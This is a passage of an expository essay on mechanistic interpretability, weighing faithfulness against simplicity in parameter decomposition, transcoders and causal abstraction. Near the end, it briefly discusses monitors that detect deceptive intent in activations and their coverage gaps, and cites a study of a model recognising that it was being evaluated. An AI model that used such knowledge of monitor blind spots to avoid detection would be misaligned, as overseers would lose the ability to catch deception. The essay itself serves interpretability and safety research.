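$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{mean}\Big(\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x;\theta^*),\, f(x;\kappa(x))\big), \qquad \kappa(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{in top}\ k} P_c$$

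$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{in top}\ k}\;\sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

The faithfulness loss is zero when the components add up to the original weights $\theta^*$. For minimality, the method runs the network with only the $k$ components that seem to matter most on the input $x$, and $D$ measures how far the output is from the original. The simplicity loss raises the singular values $\lambda$ of each component's matrices in each layer to the power $p$ and adds them up. A $p$ below 1 favours a few large singular values over many small ones, and so favours matrices of low rank, which have few nonzero singular values. With $p = 0.5$, one singular value of 4 adds 2 to the loss, while four values of 1 add 4.

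"Faithfulness" in this loss means only that the weights add up. Take a layer that doubles two inputs, and suppose only one input is ever nonzero at a time. Its matrix can be split in at least three ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{(separate)}$$

$$\phantom{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{(mixed)}$$

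$$\phantom{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -5 \\ -5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{(lookup)}$$

All three have a faithfulness loss of zero, as does the whole matrix left in one piece. The table shows how they handle the input (1, 0), for which the correct output is (2, 0).

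| Decomposition | Components needed | Rank of each needed component | Output after removing one unneeded component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 2 | No unneeded component |
| Separate | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | No unneeded component |
| Lookup | 1 | 1 | (2, 5) or (2, −5) |

The simplicity criterion penalizes the whole matrix, and the minimality criterion penalizes the mixed version. (If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the mixed version would be correct, so the correct version depends on the data as well as the weights.) But the lookup version does as well as the correct one in the first three columns, even though its fives are arbitrary and are cancelled out by a third component that no input needs.

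Braun and colleagues describe the same loophole in general terms. A decomposition could consist of expert networks unrelated to the original's mechanisms, plus one component that makes up the difference between their weights and the original's. To exclude this, they require that unneeded components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The last column of the table shows that the lookup version in our example fails this test. The requirement resembles Bushnaq's standard, because removing a component gives another setting of the network's own weights.

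Testing every combination would take far too much compute, so the method estimates each component's importance from gradients. This works in our example. On (1, 0), the component that gives the right answer has an effect of size 2, while the other two have effects of size 5 that cancel. With $k = 1$, the method would pick one of the larger two and get a poor output, so the minimality loss would rule out the lookup version. But gradients can badly underestimate a component's importance in deeper networks, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

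Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms. In one of them, 40 features share 10 dimensions, so standard matrix factorisation could have found at most 10 components. The method's components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones, but were about 6 per cent too small.

Another network computed $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, though some components also computed part of another function. This overlap was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

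These results are good on mechanistic faithfulness, but the method needed a lot of tuning, including of $k$. Each component also takes as much memory to store as the whole network.

### Removing unneeded parts at random, or in the worst way

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method cheaper in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and train a separate small network to predict how important each subcomponent is on a given input. An importance $g$ of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that it can go. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by

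$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. Another penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

In the lookup example, the output on (1, 0) becomes $(2,\, 5(r_2 - r_3))$, where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the random numbers for the two unneeded components that affect this input. The average squared error is 25/6, about 4.2. The separate version has no error, whatever the random numbers are.

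The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the small networks that Braun and colleagues had used, and in two harder ones where the older method had failed. It doesn't directly find components that span several ranks or layers, so researchers have to assemble these from subcomponents afterwards. That was easy in these networks because the researchers already knew the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the desired properties can conflict, and that the weight on each loss reflects how much the researcher cares about the corresponding property.

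Random removal can fail to reveal errors that usually cancel. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each affect an output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random multipliers, the total error is typically about 0.09. Keeping every upward effect and removing every downward one would produce an error of 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added such an adversary to training in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, uses gradients to search for the multipliers that damage the output most, but it can change only the subcomponents it has marked as unimportant. Two terms in the training loss are for mechanistic faithfulness, one using these adversarial multipliers and the other using random ones. A third term penalises the importances, and a fourth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the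 original weights.

The fifth term is for simplicity, since even a rank-one piece may do two unrelated jobs. Let two mechanisms write the same direction but read different ones:

$$u\,v_1^{\top} + u\,v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^{\top}$$

Their sum is still rank one. If they are never needed together, merging them leaves the number of subcomponents per input unchanged, so the importance penalty doesn't discourage it. The extra term charges a subcomponent more per use the more often it is needed:

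$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

for one that is fully important on $n$ tokens. If each mechanism is needed on 50 tokens, the merged piece costs 666 and two separate pieces cost 567. On its own, this term would encourage ever narrower pieces. The adversary limits this, because pieces invented for particular inputs usually interfere when someone leaves them switched on elsewhere.

### Results on a language model

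Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 subcomponents were important for a token, or eight or nine per matrix, although some of the matrices could have a rank of 768.

How well the decomposition matches the model depends on what the researchers leave out. They report the model's loss on new text and the fraction of its original training it took to reach that loss.

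| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The first two rows show that the subcomponents' weights nearly sum to those of the original model. The fourth row is more relevant to someone reading an explanation, because it uses only the subcomponents that the explanation would mention. With only those subcomponents, the model performs like the original did about an eighth of the way through training, so the explanation would leave out much of what the model learned.

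The results are worse under worst-case removal. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and it rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore wrecks the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, but they don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny interference effects from a great many unused parts, and no short description could be robust to that. They suggest asking instead for robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. In their view, a description that leaves out the unused parts is then mostly faithful, and being shorter is usually worth the loss of faithfulness. Olah is similarly willing to ignore the small singular values that superposition produces.

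The results against transcoders are mixed. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, their decomposition increased the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, whether they measured sparsity by active units or by active parameters. But they had trained the decomposition to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained and tested the tools on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a consistent lead, though its performance depended less than the transcoders' did on being tested the way it was trained.

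The subcomponents also seem about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. When a language model had to pick out the one text in a group that did not activate a given unit, it did about as well with subcomponents as with transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. The method used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the original number available, with similar sparsity and accuracy (this count is slightly different from the one that gave 10,000 above). The number of transcoder features in use rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size. A stable number of subcomponents removes one source of clutter that can also make a transcoder unfaithful, but it doesn't prove that the subcomponents are the right ones.

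The method can also decompose attention, which attribution graphs built on transcoders usually hold fixed. In the second layer of this model, several attention heads attend to the previous few tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents that spans the heads. When they removed the interaction between the two subcomponents, attention to those tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

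The researchers also tried editing the model, since a decomposition of the weights should show which weights to change. One subcomponent is active where the model is about to complete an emoticon. Adding the direction for the letter "o" to the subcomponent's output made the model much more likely to produce ":o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning did better than the manual edit on nearby text but disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers say they chose a favourable case and that the investigation is very preliminary.

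### What the weights leave unexplained

A list of the weights that matter on an input doesn't yet explain the computation, because subcomponents interact at the MLP's neurons, where each neuron responds to the sum of their contributions. If one subcomponent contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs zero, which can't be predicted from either contribution alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them. Their early analysis suggests that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they consider this far from definitive.

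Simplicity is harder to judge than the figure of 205 subcomponents per token suggests. In a transcoder, the weights show exactly when a feature becomes active. In a parameter decomposition, a separate transformer predicts each subcomponent's importance from activations throughout the model, including those at later tokens. These predictions help identify the relevant subcomponents but don't explain why they are important. The researchers also say that the field has no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and that rank and frequency are only proxies.

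The method also depends on weight linearity, the assumption Heimersheim is unsure about. Braun and colleagues found that it approximately held in their small networks, but they consider it an open empirical question whether it holds in larger ones. The 67-million-parameter model is a much harder test than those networks, but nobody knows its true mechanisms, and it is about one-sixtieth the size of the Gemma model Shabalin and Piotrowski used to test transcoders.

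## Why faithfulness is usually ranked first, and what is said against it

None of these tools fully meets both criteria, so researchers often have to give up some faithfulness to gain simplicity, or the reverse. Olah would rather give up simplicity. His reasons amount to three claims:

1. An unfaithful account can be wrong without any sign that it is wrong.
2. It may fail on unfamiliar inputs, where researchers have no test results and most need an explanation.
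3. A faithful but cluttered account takes more effort to understand, but what it teaches is true.

If all three are right, losing simplicity slows the work down, while losing faithfulness undermines the "explanations we can really deeply trust" that Olah hopes to get from the field.

The XOR network is good evidence that errors can stay hidden, since its cross-layer transcoder had perfect scores but skipped half of the computation. Clutter is easier to notice because anyone can count features, but it can also hide errors. Nobody can check ten million features one at a time, so a mostly faithful account of that size could contain thousands of unnoticed false features. A short account contains fewer claims, and a researcher can test each of them. So even someone who cares only about faithfulness has a reason to want some simplicity.

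It is less certain how often unfaithful accounts fail on unfamiliar inputs. Such failures are easy to construct in small networks. For language models, the closest evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who perturbed a model's activations and found that their replacement model's errors grew from layer to layer. They started from ordinary prompts, so the test doesn't show how a transcoder performs on unfamiliar text.

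A transcoder that is faithful on its training data can also be wrong on other inputs. Suppose a layer has a neuron that responds only to computer code, and a researcher trains a transcoder on news articles. The transcoder could correctly represent every neuron that news articles activate but have no feature for the code neuron, so its predictions on code would be wrong.

### The weights as an explanation

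The claim that clutter only adds effort fails in the extreme case. A network's weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it computes, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. Reading the roughly 4 billion parameters of Gemma 3 4B at one per second, without a break, would take about 127 years.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a similar case, the complete record of a network's calculations on one input. They accept this record as a valid mechanistic explanation because it concerns the model itself, refers to real parts of it, gives an unbroken causal chain and makes testable predictions. But they don't consider it a good explanation, because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and doesn't help anyone predict anything new.

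This objection defeats a strict ranking, in which any gain in faithfulness outweighs any loss of simplicity. A researcher who followed it would always choose the model's weights over a transcoder. Olah doesn't go that far, since he is willing to leave the side effects of superposition out of a description. A more defensible position is that an explanation needs a minimum of both faithfulness and simplicity, and that beyond this minimum, added faithfulness is usually worth more than added simplicity.

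Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a minimum, requiring an explanation to be valid before researchers use other qualities to choose among the valid ones. But their conditions for validity mostly concern what kind of explanation it is. They count accuracy among the other qualities, and allow that researchers may sometimes trade it off against simplicity. Their framework therefore supports having a minimum more than ranking faithfulness first.

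### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

Preferring the more faithful explanation is of little use if the available tests can't identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations of the same model, both apparently valid.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes the XOR of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers checked every circuit left after removing some of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations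 on average, 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested candidate neurons with interchange interventions. In this test, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap of its intermediate value. The search found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed every test, including matches for both algorithms.

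The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of these explanations may compete only because the circuit test is lenient. If a network contains three redundant routes to the answer, each route passes as a circuit on its own, but the network uses them all. A faithful account would list all three, so the circuits would be parts of one explanation. The interchange test is stricter because it checks the effects of changes inside the network, but two different algorithms still passed it.

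Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose among the explanations that pass. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Using simplicity this way would still be compatible with ranking faithfulness first, because simplicity would only break ties.

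Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the design of the test already requires a form of simplicity. They studied causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, in which an algorithm explains a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with a reversible function called an alignment map, then swap part of the result and convert it back. Most researchers use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

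Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, the map can identify the input from the activations, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a chosen place. When a swap requires a different answer, the map can convert the result into activations that produce it. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

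They tested this on a task where Mary and John go to the shop, one gives the other a drink, and the model must work out who receives it. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second person named is the giver. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, the algorithm matched a Pythia model with 410 million parameters almost perfectly at every stage of its training, even when the model had its initial random weights and could not do the task at all. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

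Complex maps have practical limits. When the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, the match was poor, so testing on new data can reveal some false explanations. In another task, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the most complex map was too small. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

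Passing an intervention test means little if the researcher can translate between the explanation and the network in any way they like. A transcoder leaves less room for this problem, since each feature reads one fixed direction and writes another. Bushnaq's standard has a similar gap, because it does not specify which changes to the weights count as removing a part. Both the test and the standard need the translation to be simple, which is different from needing the explanation to be simple. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the translation may be.

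### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a stronger case for simplicity. They include it among the explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. In their view, the three most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts data that nobody used in constructing it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score

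$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is a measure of its complexity.

Suppose an explanation assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 independent observations. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is −15.2 bits. Adding a special case raises the probabilities to 0.95 and the first term to −7.4 bits, but makes the explanation 10 bits longer. The gain of 7.8 bits is smaller than the 10 bits added, so the special case is probably an artificial patch. With 1,000 observations, the gain would be 78 bits, and the special case would be worth including.

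Whether the simpler transcoder is the faithful one depends on what researchers count. When the XOR network's whole expression is true, the lookup has one active feature, while the network has three active neurons. Over all inputs, the lookup needs eight features and the network only five neurons, and the gap widens quickly with more XORs. Olah's datapoint feature also reduces the number of active features on one input by adding a special case to the dictionary. In both examples, the faithful account is shorter if researchers count the whole dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly prefer description length to counting active features.

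These examples favour simplicity because researchers built the networks from short rules. A language model may have learned many exceptions, and its arithmetic may be partly a collection of heuristics. The shortest account of such a model could be wrong because it leaves out the exceptions. Simplicity is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that training tends to produce simple mechanisms, which researchers have not yet shown for language models.

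In an earlier study, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how simplicity and faithfulness interact. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer attended more to larger numbers and copied whatever it attended to. The researchers used this explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy, and compared 102 ways of constructing the proof. The table shows four of them. The networks' true accuracy averaged 99.9 per cent.

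| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network into three paths and check them on a reduced set of cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to reduce the cases further | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without using the fact that some terms hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

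Writing the shorter proofs took more understanding of the network, and the guarantees were weaker. The proofs replaced parts of the network with approximations to save calculations, which made them less faithful. The study therefore supports the claim that a short proof with a strong guarantee is evidence of real understanding, but not the broader claim that shorter explanations are more likely to be true.

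Faithfulness also mattered among proofs of the same length. Proofs that treated attention as if it depended on a single direction gave better guarantees for networks where this was closer to the truth. An important advantage of this approach is that a poor explanation cannot score well, because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, which weakens the guarantee.

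Worst-case guarantees weaken as errors combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the attention head's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was so large that the guarantee became useless. Their network had a single layer, and they suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

### If only wrong predictions matter

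In a comment on the XOR experiment, Jacob Drori wrote that he cares about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new kinds of input. He suggested giving the network inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer transcoder makes mistakes that the per-layer ones avoid. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. He pointed out that adding $x$ to itself $y$ times gives the same answer as the multiplication method taught at school for every pair of numbers, even though the two methods are different.

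The XOR network itself can illustrate Lange's point. Suppose the final output comes from four features like the illustrative $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$, one for each way of making the expression true. For any inputs between −1 and 1, their combined output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a - b| + |c - d| - 3\big)$$

The two-step network gives exactly the same result. If both differences are greater than 1, the network subtracts 1 from each and then another 1 from the total, while the lookup subtracts 3 at once. If either difference is 1 or less, both outputs are zero. Drori's test would show no difference in the final output anywhere in this range.

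The network and the lookup can give different outputs outside the range. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and gives a final output of 1, although $c$ XOR $d$ is false. The lookup gives 0, so it misses this mistake, which an account that follows the network's two steps would predict. Whether the lookup passes Drori's standard therefore depends on how far the new inputs go beyond the old ones.

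Two methods that give the same answer for every input can give different answers once a step is removed. One way to multiply 23 by 14 is to add 23 fourteen times, and leaving out one addition changes the answer from 322 to 299. The school method adds 92 and 230, so leaving out one of these gives 230 or 92. A researcher who wants to edit a model has to know which method it uses, while someone who only needs its answers can use whichever explanation is simpler.

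Lange and colleagues also want to know whether a model works out the answer to a maths problem or recalls it, and whether its written reasoning reflects what it computes. Correctly predicting the answer doesn't settle either question. The disagreement with Drori is much smaller if "new inputs" include changes inside the network, because an account that also predicts the effects of those changes correctly meets most of what researchers mean by mechanistic faithfulness.

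### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team proposes judging success differently, by progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards specific problems in AI safety. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail. It still supports curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the results.

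Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being evaluated, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, worked better than more complex methods.

On this view, neither faithfulness nor simplicity is valuable for its own sake. A transcoder has to do something useful that a method requiring fewer resources can't. This is a reasonable demand, especially since a good reconstruction score is such weak evidence about mechanism. But a proxy task can have the same weakness. If it contains only familiar situations, an unfaithful tool can succeed at it and then fail in unfamiliar ones. The pragmatic approach still needs a way to find out whether success will carry over to new situations, and knowing the mechanism is one way.

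Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier argument along these lines. Critics of one method for finding an algorithm in a network warned that swapping activations can switch on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered, in part, that the method still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

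Some of the replies to the DeepMind team are about how research makes progress. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. These examples are persuasive, but they leave out all the curiosity-driven work that led nowhere.

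A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that understanding a model and changing its behaviour are separate goals, and that the one with a clear metric will crowd out the other. Interpretability methods take extra work and compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so research continues only if it scores well, whether or not it leads to understanding. The essay's example is tools that translate activations into text. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to the text, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to improving the metric.

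The warning about incentives is plausible, but faithfulness and simplicity may not conflict as sharply as it suggests. Gross and colleagues used a measurable goal, a guarantee of accuracy, that rewarded explanations for being both short and faithful. Finding such goals for large models is harder.

### What different uses require

A researcher looking for hypotheses can use a fairly unfaithful tool if someone tests the results by other means. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, used features to find the curve that represents position in a line of text, then confirmed it with interventions. Simplicity matters more at this stage, because a researcher can't get ideas from a graph that is too large to read. Faithfulness still matters, since a tool that produces mostly false leads wastes time.

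Steering depends on how later layers respond to a change in the activations. A researcher can add a feature's direction and observe the output without knowing whether the original layer computes that feature, so an unfaithful transcoder can still supply a useful direction. Choosing the right direction is easier when the feature has a clear and specific meaning. Tests on familiar prompts may miss side effects on other prompts, so a steering method for wide deployment needs either much broader testing or a better understanding of the mechanism.

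Monitoring means detecting something in a model's activations, such as an intention to deceive, whenever it is present. This requires features that correspond to what the model represents, on both familiar and unfamiliar text. It does not necessarily require a correct account of how the model computed those representations. Feature absorption is a particular danger for monitoring because it leaves gaps in what a general feature detects.

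Partial coverage may still be useful. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda thinks that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill in the gaps. On a simple reading, a monitor with that coverage would catch about 81 per cent of cases and miss 19 per cent. Adding an equally good monitor with independent mistakes would reduce the share missed to about 4 per cent. The second monitor would add much less if both failed on the same unfamiliar inputs.

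The most demanding use is assurance about untested inputs. An engineer who wants to rule out a behaviour needs an account that is faithful even about parts of the model that no test has activated. The account must also be simple enough for a person or a proof to cover every case, which the raw weights of a large model are not. Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, says that models are too complex and messy for researchers to understand enough of them to give such guarantees.
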